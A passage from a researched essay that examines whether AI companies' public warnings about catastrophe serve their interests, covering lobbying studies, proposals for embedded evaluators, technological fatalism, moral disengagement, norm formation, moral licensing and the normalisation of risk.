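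King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also began as self-regulation. The institute twice gave the government's nuclear regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs "informed outsiders" to administer penalties.

### How AI companies influence policy

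AI has no emissions register, and much of the industry's lobbying is private. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), therefore held 17 interviews with policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They asked which channels of influence mattered most in the United States:

| Channel | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|
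| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding and shaping academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information reaches officials | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Companies set the agenda in part by telling officials that regulation would mean losing an arms race with China, and by publishing voluntary safety policies that could become the starting point for legislation. Some interviewees thought the standing of technology executives made officials more receptive, and one mentioned the appeal of being near "the cool tech CEO".

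Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. These answers favour the pre-emption claim over Sacks's. A former congressional staffer described the hybrid that Karpf suspects, in which large companies get their existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them.

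The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place in early 2024, before the companies' proposals of 2026. The counts measure how often interviewees mentioned a channel, not how well it worked. Wei and colleagues cautioned against concluding that the industry had already captured American AI policy, and most of their interviewees did not think it had.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues were far more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), calling the industry's influence an emergency. They identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The mechanisms include hyping technologies and "ethics washing", or posing as a guardian of safety without taking meaningful action. Yet the most common argument for leaving companies alone, found in 16 of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape.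 Warnings of catastrophe were not among the 11 recurring arguments they identified, and one of the 27 mechanisms is playing down risks.

The articles came mostly from Reuters coverage between late 2023 and early 2025. The coding also involved a lot of judgement, and the two coders had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles before they discussed their differences. Even so, the pattern counts against the view that warnings of doom are the industry's main way of fighting regulation, because companies that wanted fewer rules mostly made the arguments companies usually make.

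### Evaluators with a desk at the company

In September 2026, Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies, citing the supervisors who sit inside banks. This seems to address the weakness of Responsible Care, since somebody other than the company would check its work. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, whereas evaluators at an AI company would be there by invitation.

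Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earned that much, he argued, the money would come from people deeply invested in Anthropic. If they earned a fifth as much for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, they would eventually apply for a job there. He compared the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's accounts before its collapse in 2001. He quoted the blogger SE Gyges, who had objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority over it held by METR, the nonprofit evaluator Amodei named.

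In King and Lenox's terms, these evaluators would be informed, but Karpf doubts that they would remain outsiders. He wrote within days of the proposal, so he was predicting the effect of incentives without a record to draw on. An evaluator could still embarrass a company by publishing damaging findings or resigning in protest. Amodei called for legislation two months later. A law would solve part of the problem by preventing companies from dismissing the evaluators, but they would still be tempted by better-paid jobs, as bank supervisors are.

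### A warning three days after a filing

Anthropic filed a confidential draft prospectus for its share offering on 1 June 2026. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, which called for the option of a coordinated slowdown. The company had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Fudan University. The university's analysts noted that the evidence of danger was also evidence of technical leadership. An investor who read how much of Anthropic's code Claude now wrote might have been worried, impressed or both. On 9 June Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

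Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said of the appeal, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down" (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, 2026). He thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

The dates alone prove little, because Amodei had been giving similar warnings for years and a company growing this fast is nearly always close to a funding round or a product launch. The more serious objection is that the appeal put little at risk. Any pause depended on rivals slowing down too, so investors had little reason to fear one. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, but observed that he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

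Frightening a government carries risks, though, because a company that advertises danger can't control who takes the warning seriously. On 12 June the US Commerce Department cited national security and ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. Fudan University's analysts wondered drily whether officials had read the appeal closely, but nobody has shown that the appeal prompted the order.

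### Motives and effects

A builder's interest in giving a warning makes the warning weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. Dentists earn money by finding cavities, and some of their patients do have cavities. Suppose someone puts the chance that a technology is dangerous at 10 per cent, and thinks its builder would warn 90 per cent of the time if it were dangerous and 30 per cent of the time if it were not. Hearing the warning should raise the estimate to 25 per cent. If the builder were equally likely to warn in either case, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. A listener who gives the warning no weight can still judge the danger from other evidence, some of which comes from people with no product to sell.

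Two of the critics object mainly to the warnings' effects rather than the motives behind them. Calo thought that most signatories of the extinction statement were genuinely concerned, and Karpf wrote that he believes Amodei has a conscience. If von der Leyen's praise for voluntary rules helped to weaken European law, it would have done so however sincere the signatories were.

Bad motives can have good effects. DuPont stood to profit from the end of CFCs, but Lyon judged that the environmental benefits probably outweighed any loss of competition. Wei and colleagues define capture as requiring both industry influence and a policy outcome that harms the public. By that definition, to show that warnings have led to capture, critics would have to compare the rules that followed with those that governments would have made without the warnings, which is much harder than finding a motive.

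## The case that builders think the technology is coming anyway

Fatalists think nobody could stop the technology, even if all its builders agreed to try, whereas builders who blame competition think stopping would work if everybody did it. On the fatalist view, the people who build AI are not responsible for its arrival, and all anyone can ask is that they build it well.

The general idea is called technological determinism. In its strong form, it holds that technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates how society changes, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, traced the AI version to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer. In 1983 Vinge declared that a technological transformation of humanity was inevitable, though he couldn't predict how it would happen and thought the process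 "not important". A decade later he gave three causes: accelerating technological progress, machines that design better machines, and people's determination to get there before their rivals.

Both explanations therefore involve rivalry, but a fatalist treats it as a fixed fact about people, while a builder who blames competition thinks a treaty with good inspections could remove it.

### What Oppenheimer, Altman and Hinton said

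Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, gave the best-known account of why scientists build dangerous things. He gave it in 1954, at a closed hearing on his security clearance, partly to explain why his objections to the hydrogen bomb had faded once a workable design existed. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said, as quoted in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). He added that people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success.

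Oppenheimer was describing an attraction that scientists could in principle resist, though people sometimes take his remark for fatalism. In his account, they go ahead because they like the problem. He also had a reason to attribute his change of mind to physics, because the board was examining his loyalty. The Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance anyway, and the US government vacated that decision only in 2022, according to the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*.

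The email that led to OpenAI comes closer to fatalism. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman told Elon Musk that he had thought a lot about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". "If it's going to happen anyway", he reasoned, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, the researchers would get "startup-like compensation if it works", and the project would "aggressively support all regulation". Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the record of Musk's later lawsuit.

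Altman went from treating AI as inevitable to arguing for competition in a single sentence. But even if AI was bound to come, it didn't follow that he should help it come sooner, and the original Manhattan Project was an enormous effort to build a weapon sooner. By September 2017, OpenAI's founders were arguing about who would control the result. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal included avoiding "an AGI dictatorship", and that he feared Musk could end up with "absolute control".

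Geoffrey Hinton has given different reasons for his work on AI. At a conference in 2015, he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, and Hinton said that he could give "the usual arguments", but that in truth "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Fortune (2023) reported that when he left Google in May 2023, he expressed regret for his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have".

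Hinton later qualified the regret. In December 2024 he said that he had no guilty regret and would do the same again in the same circumstances, but wished he had thought about safety earlier (CKPG Today, *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner*, 2024). A year later, Sun (2025) quoted his reason, that he had expected AI to be mainly good and "wasn't very aware of the risks".

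These explanations don't fit together perfectly. If the "usual arguments" Hinton mentioned in 2015 included his "normal excuse" of 2023, he had already said that excuse wasn't his real reason. He could plausibly have been unaware of the risks in the 1980s, when he did much of the founding work, but that is less plausible for 2015. At the same conference, he told The New Yorker's reporter that less intelligent things had no good record of controlling more intelligent ones. But he didn't expect AI before 2070, which may have made the danger easy to set aside.

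### Moral disengagement

In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, the psychologist Albert Bandura (1999) described several ways that people with ordinary moral standards do harm without condemning themselves. They displace responsibility when they attribute their actions to an authority that ordered them. They diffuse it when so many people contribute to a harm that nobody feels answerable. They use advantageous comparison when they set their conduct beside something worse. Bandura's example is an arms dealer named Terpil who, when asked about supplying torture equipment to the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin, compared himself to the people at Dow Chemical who sold napalm.

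Bandura also described people who see their harmful conduct as "forced by compelling circumstances rather than as a personal decision". He treated this as a form of shifting blame, and it is the closest of his mechanisms to technological fatalism.

| Statement | Closest mechanism | Why the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer, 1954: "technically sweet" | None, only the pull of the problem | He described something scientists choose to do |
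| Altman, 2015: AI will "happen anyway", so better not Google first | Compelling circumstances and advantageous comparison | He was proposing a project, not excusing harm already done |
| Hinton, 2015: discovery is "too sweet" | None, only the pull of the problem | He passed over the usual justifications |
| Hinton, 2023: "somebody else would have" | Diffused responsibility | He called it an excuse and expressed regret |

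Bandura's concept of displaced responsibility, in which people attribute their actions to orders from an authority, doesn't fit Oppenheimer, Altman or Hinton. Oppenheimer worked for a government at war but didn't claim to have been following orders, and nobody ordered Altman or Hinton to do their work.

Bandura tested how diffusion of responsibility affects behaviour in a 1975 study with two colleagues. They asked participants to punish others for poor performance with what the participants thought were electric shocks. Participants chose harsher shocks when the group shared responsibility than when each person was responsible for the decision. But the experiment differs greatly from work in an AI lab, where most staff believe they are doing good. *AI virtues* (2020) extends Bandura's theory to AI practitioners and recommends prudence as a remedy. The advice is reasonable, but the paper doesn't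 establish how many practitioners need it.

Quotations are weak evidence for any of these mechanisms, because someone who had correctly judged that AI was unstoppable would use the same words as someone looking for an excuse. Speakers also adapt their words to the listener. Altman was pitching a project to a potential backer, and Hinton was talking to a reporter about leaving his job.

Knowing how hard a builder had looked for a way to stop would be more revealing. Bandura observed that people who justify violence first rule out peaceful options as ineffective, then compare their own conduct with what an adversary might do. Altman follows the same order in his email, dismissing the possibility of stopping in one line and turning to Google in the next, though he may have thought about stopping for months before he wrote it. Amodei thinks a pause is undesirable as well as infeasible, so he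 has little reason to find out whether it is feasible.

### How the belief can make itself true

Imagine a lab that fears AI but would rather help build it than leave it to others. The lab values a world without the technology at 10, a world in which it helped build the technology at 6, and a world in which only others built it at 4. It also assumes that the technology is certain to arrive if it joins in. If q is the chance that others will build it anyway, standing aside is worth

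4q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 6q.

Joining is worth 6, so the lab joins whenever q is above two-thirds. If every lab puts q at 70 per cent, they all join and the technology arrives, but if they all put it at 60 per cent, they stand aside and it doesn't. A fairly small difference in belief decides the outcome, and labs that join will conclude they were right about each other. Altman's "almost definitely not" would put him well above the threshold.

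Builders' fear could keep AI from being built only if every capable builder shared it. A company that thinks AI is harmless will build it whatever the others expect, and the frightened labs would then be right that it is coming. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 extinction statement, which gave the signatories some reason to expect such a company. Still, fear of being late can draw in companies that would otherwise have waited, and Fisher and Severini argued that belief in AI's transformative power creates this pressure to build it first.

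Even people who asked for a pause doubted it would happen. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, emailed 143 early signatories of the March 2023 moratorium letter, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and one said he didn't believe any signatory expected one. Most had signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and one thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. The sample was small and self-selected, but these were the people most likely to be optimistic about a pause.

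Legislators heard much the same argument. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that Altman gave senators only two options. OpenAI could release its technology gradually, giving institutions time to adjust, or it could build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. He did not include the option of not building it. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", which the study attributes to a "logic of inevitability" that discourages laws to slow or shape AI. The study overstates that effect in Blumenthal's case, because he doubted a pause would happen but still wanted strict rules. In September 2023, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed licensing the developers of the most advanced models.

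The way builders write may help to spread the belief. Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, argued that talk of AGI as "possible, if not inevitable" influences how people develop, fund and regulate AI. They also doubted that AGI was possible, but their point about influence doesn't depend on that. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) criticises a 2024 essay in which Altman wrote that "we" had learned to melt sand, turn it into computer chips and end up with AI. His "we" was all of humanity, although particular people had made the bets that led to AI. Bandura gave a cruder example of this style, a driver who told the police that a telephone pole was approaching and that he was trying to swerve out of its way when it hit him.

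The same critique is less convincing about Amodei. It quotes his remark that AI could get humanity more quickly to where it was "already headed", but he was writing about democracy and the rule of law. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) notes that some of AI's critics are fatalistic too, and regard reform as futile.

### Technologies that people left alone

In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts challenged the idea that every feasible and attractive technology soon arrives, which would make fatalism common sense if it were true. Her group went on to study "resisted technological temptations", technologies that people left alone despite strong incentives to pursue them. The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argued in *Paths Untaken*, also from 2022, that such restraint is more common than most people assume.

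Some of the examples are substantial:

- **Nuclear power.** American utilities ordered no new reactors for about 30 years from the late 1970s, though the country had the expertise and the demand for electricity.
- **Solar geoengineering.** Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet for perhaps a few billion dollars a year, but no government has tried it on a large scale. Harvard researchers gave up even a small balloon experiment in 2024, after years of opposition.
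- **Strep A vaccines.** The bacterium kills roughly half a million people a year. US regulators barred vaccines made from it from 1979 to 2006, because an early trial had suggested that one might cause rheumatic fever.
- **Human cloning.** Scottish scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Human germline editing, which makes heritable changes to DNA, has also remained very rare.

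Not all of these were acts of restraint. Rising construction costs and slowing demand did much to end the American reactor orders, while France kept building until reactors supplied most of its electricity. A strep A vaccine has also proved hard to make, and none was on the market nearly two decades after the ban ended.

The more serious objection is that few of these technologies promised their builders nearly as much profit or power as AI does. Cloning a person would earn little money. A country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with countries that had paid nothing, and strep A mostly kills people in poor countries, who cannot pay much for a vaccine. Weapons are a closer comparison because they offer power. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, but it still had nuclear ones, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological programme after signing the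 1972 treaty that banned such weapons.

Grace answered that if a technology would probably ruin the people who made it, they should find it no more tempting than a machine that sprays filth in its owner's eyes, which anyone could build but nobody has bothered to. Her argument works for builders who are nearly sure of disaster, but less well for someone who, like Amodei in 2023, thinks catastrophe is possible though unlikely, because a large enough reward could still make the risk look worthwhile.

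The historical cases therefore count against the belief that people always build what they can, but they don't show that anyone could permanently prevent AI from being built. Cloning and geoengineering may yet arrive, as a fatalist could reply, but if no delay is ever long enough to count as restraint, no evidence could contradict the fatalist's belief. Even if AI were certain to arrive, a ten-year delay would be worth having if Amodei is right about how much an extra year or two of study could achieve.

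## How warnings could strengthen or weaken safety norms

A warning that stops nobody can still change what people in a field expect of one another. Scholars of politics and organisations have described two opposite ways this might happen. Builders who talk openly about catastrophe may help create safety norms that later bind them too. Or the talk may replace precautions, because it satisfies critics, eases consciences or makes the danger familiar. Most of these mechanisms come from research on other subjects, including votes for women, the enlargement of the European Union and the loss of a space shuttle. To apply them to AI, we need to ask what each would look like at an AI company.

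### From a warning to a norm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how norms spread between countries in three stages. A norm emerges when campaigners, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade others to accept a new standard of behaviour. For example, after Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859, he set out to convince armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. If enough countries accept the standard, it reaches a tipping point and cascades. Governments then adopt it largely because their peers have, and they want to belong and be well thought of. In the last stage, people follow the norm without thinking about it, which is why hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote.

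An international norm tends to reach its tipping point when about a third of countries have adopted it. Twenty countries had given women the vote by 1930, more than 80 years after the campaign began at Seneca Falls, and about 48 more did so in the next 20 years. Support for a ban on landmines grew much faster, from 60 countries in May 1997 to 124 that December. It also matters which countries adopt a norm. France and Britain made landmines, so their support counted for more than that of a country with none to give up. AI builders also have something to give up, which is a reason to think their warnings could strengthen a norm more than the same words from a critic.

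A warning could make a large difference near a tipping point, where persuading one more lab to take a precaution leads the others to follow. Suppose six labs each gain 1 point by skipping the precaution, but lose 0.4 points, in embarrassment and lost recruits, for every other lab that takes it. If only two labs take it out of conviction, a third would lose just 0.8 points by skipping it, so it skips and the norm never spreads. If a warning persuades the third lab, a fourth would lose 1.2 points by skipping, so it joins and the last two follow. Once all six take the precaution, each would lose 2 points by dropping it and gain only 1, so the practice would survive even if nobody believed in it any more.

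But a safety norm has to specify a precaution for the labs to take. Finnemore and Sikkink quote the political scientist James Fearon's observation that social norms take the form "Good people do X in situations A, B, C". The 2023 extinction statement specifies no action, so no signatory could breach it. Amodei's proposal to embed outside evaluators is a better candidate for a norm, because anyone can find out whether a company has them.

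If warnings are building norms, companies that skip a precaution should feel obliged to explain why. Finnemore and Sikkink applied this test to the United States, which kept justifying its use of landmines in South Korea. It would not have needed to do so unless it recognised a norm against landmines. Excuses like these are a sign that a norm exists, even when the one making them is breaking it.

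The theory describes norms that spread much better than it predicts which ones will. Many of the people who campaigned for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, but the norm against alcohol never reached a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink conceded that nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will. If AI progresses as fast as its builders expect, a norm that took as long to spread as women's suffrage would arrive far too late.

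### Builders held to their own words

Insincere warnings might also bind the people who give them. *The Community Trap* (Schimmelfennig, 2001) explains the European Union's eastward expansion this way. In the early 1990s only three of the 12 member states, Britain, Denmark and Germany, wanted an early and firm commitment to admit the former communist countries. Spain, Greece, Portugal and Ireland stood to lose subsidies, and France feared that Germany would gain influence. The applicants had almost no leverage. Most of them did 40 to 65 per cent of their trade with the EU, but they accounted for no more than about 5 per cent of its external trade. At first they got only association agreements, as their weak position would suggest. Yet in 1998 the EU opened membership talks with five of them.

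Schimmelfennig's explanation was that the members had always described their community as one for all of Europe's liberal democracies, and the applicants and their allies reminded them of this. Governments that opposed enlargement for selfish reasons could not say so without damaging their credibility, so they were "rhetorically entrapped". Speakers can be trapped this way even if they never meant what they said, provided that they said it publicly, the standard was clear and they care about their reputation with the people who hold them to it.

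Speakers can avoid being held to their words by reinterpreting them, denying that they apply, or appealing to another value the audience shares. AI builders can make such an appeal by arguing that holding back would help authoritarian states. Most of their warnings also commit them to very little. For example, an executive who has always said that AI might kill everyone and that his company should build it anyway is acting consistently when he builds it.

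Conditional promises are harder to back out of. If Anthropic's rivals offered a pause that everyone could verify, the company would have trouble refusing, because Favaro and Clark have written that they would expect it to join. Campaigners such as ControlAI, which keeps a dated list of executives' remarks, are collecting statements they could use to hold companies to such promises.

We could see the trap working if critics quoted a builder's words and the builder then gave up something it had been defending. If the builder offered a new justification but didn't change its conduct, it would have escaped. Even a concession might have other causes. *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* (Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2024) reopened the question of whether the theory still fits EU and NATO enlargement after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which gave governments an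 obvious security motive. Similarly, an AI company that tightens its rules after a hack might be responding to the hack rather than to critics who quoted its warnings.

*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013) argues that a gap between what companies say about corporate social responsibility (CSR) and what they do can stimulate improvement, so closing the gap by saying less may be a mistake. An employee who wants more safety testing has a stronger case if the chief executive has just warned publicly that the product is dangerous.

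In their later paper *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), the same three scholars paid more attention to what can go wrong between talk and action. Keeping a promise depends on other people, competing goals and a future that the speaker can't control. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) describes how managers' rhetoric at first attracts their employees' attention and scrutiny, but if the managers mainly go on persuading themselves, tensions build and employees disengage. For aspirational talk to help at an AI company, staff would have to use the company's warnings in arguments over budgets and release dates, and sometimes win. The AI employees' petition of July 2026 suggests that many were still engaged, although it asked governments to act as well as employers.

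### How talk could take the place of precautions

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave a less hopeful account of the same gap in 1977. They argued that organisations adopt policies, departments and job titles because society expects them to, then keep these separate from daily work if they would interfere with it. This separation, known as decoupling, can last for years because managers and outsiders take the policy on trust. Meyer and Rowan pointed to schools, which check teachers' qualifications carefully but seldom check what happens in the classroom. Chemical firms had ample opportunity to do the same under Responsible Care because they assessed themselves.

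A decoupled AI company would publish longer and longer safety policies that never delayed a release. It would also show people the policies more readily than it would let them watch its decisions. Allowing embedded evaluators would therefore be evidence against decoupling, but only if they could see how the company decides what to train and when to release it, and could tell others what they saw.

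Moral licensing is the idea that an individual who does a good deed, or merely states good values, feels free to behave worse afterwards. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguished two forms of it in *Licensing via Credentials*. Moral credits, which a person earns by doing good, offset a later lapse that everyone still recognises as a lapse. Moral credentials change how the later act looks. After a year of giving frank interviews about extinction, an executive with credits might feel entitled to skip a safety test. If the interviews gave the executive credentials, a hurried release would look like an agonising choice, while the same release by a less anxious rival would look like greed. In either case, we would expect public warnings to be followed by more lapses, or by milder reactions to lapses.

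The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a third route in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging the seals, which the design did not allow for. But each time a shuttle returned safely, they and their managers concluded that the damage was tolerable, and they judged the next flight against that level of damage. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that people had mostly followed the rules while accepting the growing risk. In July 1985 NASA formally listed the seals as a reason not to launch, then waived the restriction for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

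The 24 successful shuttle flights before the Challenger accident were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Even if the engineers were right, there was a 79 per cent chance that all 24 flights would succeed. Someone who at first thought the two estimates equally likely should still have given the engineers' figure a 44 per cent chance afterwards. A series of AI releases without a catastrophe is similarly weak evidence of safety, and perhaps weaker, because each model is more capable than the last.

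If normalisation is under way at AI companies, events that once stopped work will start to appear in reports as known issues, and companies will move their safety thresholds after a model has crossed them. NASA's waivers suggest that warnings could contribute to this, because people can start to feel that somebody has dealt with a danger once everyone has formally acknowledged it many times.

### Do good deeds license bad ones?

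Psychologists have tested moral licensing more thoroughly than any of the other mechanisms. In the best-known early study, from 2001, participants who had selected a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. In a 2015 meta-analysis by Blanken and colleagues, covering 91 studies and 7,397 participants, the average effect was 0.31 standard deviations. At that size, someone who has just done a good deed has roughly a 59 per cent chance of behaving worse than a randomly chosen person who hasn't, compared with 50 per cent if the deed made no difference.

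However, published studies had found larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that failed experiments were less likely to be published. When Kuper and Bott corrected for this in 2019, one method reduced the effect to 0.18 and another to slightly below zero.

Xiao and colleagues then repeated one of the 2001 experiments with 932 Americans. Participants chose among five job applicants. The clearly best applicant was a white woman, a Black man or a white man, depending on the group. Participants then read about a different job and said whether it would suit one sex, or one ethnicity, better. Those who had been able to choose a Black applicant were hardly more likely than the others to favour white people for the second job. Those who had been able to choose a woman favoured men less than the others did, which is the opposite of what licensing predicts.

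*Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) tested the field by repeating randomly chosen studies online with samples two and a half times as large. Licensing appeared in 73 per cent of the original findings but only 8 per cent of the replications. Another 20 per cent of the replications showed moral consistency, in which one good act leads to another, and 72 per cent showed no effect either way.

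Licensing may still occur when other people are watching. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for publication bias, they estimated an effect of 0.51 when somebody directly observed the participants and almost exactly zero when nobody did. They concluded that people license themselves to protect a reputation, since someone whom others already admire can relax a little. This would explain why online replications fail, and it would make licensing more relevant to AI executives, who are usually being watched. But the estimate for observed participants comes from only 11 effects and 546 people, and its margin of error runs from zero to 0.79.

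*When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* reports a field experiment in which researchers hired more than 1,500 workers and told some of them about the firm's good works. Hearing about these led 24 per cent more workers to shirk their main duties. The result fits moral licensing, although cheating an employer is quite different from exposing the public to danger.

None of these experiments tested warnings. Donnelly and colleagues mention earlier research in which good deeds led to licensing when they required no sacrifice and to continued good behavior when they did. If that pattern held, signing a statement would be more likely to encourage later lapses than delaying a training run would. They also say the conditions for licensing are poorly understood. With so many failed replications, it would be rash to explain any company's conduct by its leaders' feeling that they had earned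 a lapse.

Warnings seem more likely to weaken safety norms by making observers lenient than by easing the builders' own consciences. In the example of the six labs, suppose that candid warnings make everyone more forgiving, so that a lab that skips the precaution loses 0.15 points instead of 0.4 for each lab that takes it. Even if all five other labs took the precaution, a lab that skipped it would lose only 0.75 points, less than the 1 point it gained. The labs that had joined under social pressure would drop out, leaving only those that took the precaution out of conviction. The same warning could therefore help to start a norm, by leading the third lab to join, and later weaken it.

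### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Warnings might also weaken norms about harms that AI already causes. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* criticises that editorial. Ryan Calo and others had already made the same complaint about the extinction statement as *Nature* did.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about AI's threat to humanity draw attention away from its present harms. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was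 of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause extinction by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. That concern rose slightly in the first experiment. In the second, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, where participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

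This is good evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one thing at a time. It is weaker evidence about builders' warnings, because participants read a few headlines in one sitting and the companies had not written them. It also doesn't show how a parliament divides its time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

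Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, found many of the claims speculative, and argued that this kind of thinking hinders the regulation of AI's existing harms. But some of their examples show warnings shaping policy proposals that people trying to build safety norms would welcome. The Center for AI Safety helped draft a California bill, vetoed by the governor in 2024, that would have required safety testing and made large AI companies legally liable. The bill turned a general fear into specific duties, which is roughly what Finnemore and Sikkink think an emerging norm needs. It may also have taken legislators' time away from discrimination or surveillance, but establishing that would require evidence of what they would otherwise have done.

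### How ten per cent became ordinary

AI researchers use the slang term p(doom) for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median answer was 5 per cent. Amodei gave an estimate of 10 to 25 per cent in 2023, and in 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Hinton has put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent.

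Many people outside the industry first encountered this way of talking in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Commentators saw this as either a public-relations disaster or calculated fear marketing, though influential people in AI had been giving similar odds for years.

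The figure is very high by the standards of other industries. A 10 per cent chance of extinction over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, and because extinction would kill everyone, that is also each person's annual risk of dying from it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested that an industrial activity should expose any member of the public to a risk of death of at most 1 in 10,000 a year, about a hundredth of that. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can often estimate industrial risks from past failures, and nobody can do that for superintelligence. Axios reported that inside a lab, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But in aviation or medicine, not knowing how dangerous a product is would normally be a reason for more caution.

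There is a good case for calling this candour, because a company that wanted to keep AI's dangers quiet would not have wanted Hubinger's statements or the reaction to them. He publicly agreed with a departing critic weeks before a share offering that could value his employer at $2 trillion, and he admitted to a gap in its plans that a publicist would have left out. His figure also gave outsiders something to react to. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators on AI's dangers.

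The argument that warnings normalise risk depends on a difference between the public and the labs. People in the labs routinely discussed odds that horrified millions of others, and most of those who quoted the odds kept working there. The engineers Vaughan studied also recorded the seal damage, discussed it openly in formal reviews and flew again, which shows that people can be candid about a risk and still be used to it.

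Finnemore and Sikkink observed that people stop discussing a norm once they follow it automatically. A lack of alarm inside a company could therefore mean that everyone takes a precaution, or that nobody notices any longer that it is missing. It would be more revealing to know whether the odds affect decisions. An estimate could do so if the builder had announced that it would stop training above 15 per cent, for example, but none of the estimates that Axios quoted came with such a threshold. Without one, nobody has to act differently, even if the estimate stays at 10 or 25 per cent for years while the models grow far more powerful.

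### What each account predicts

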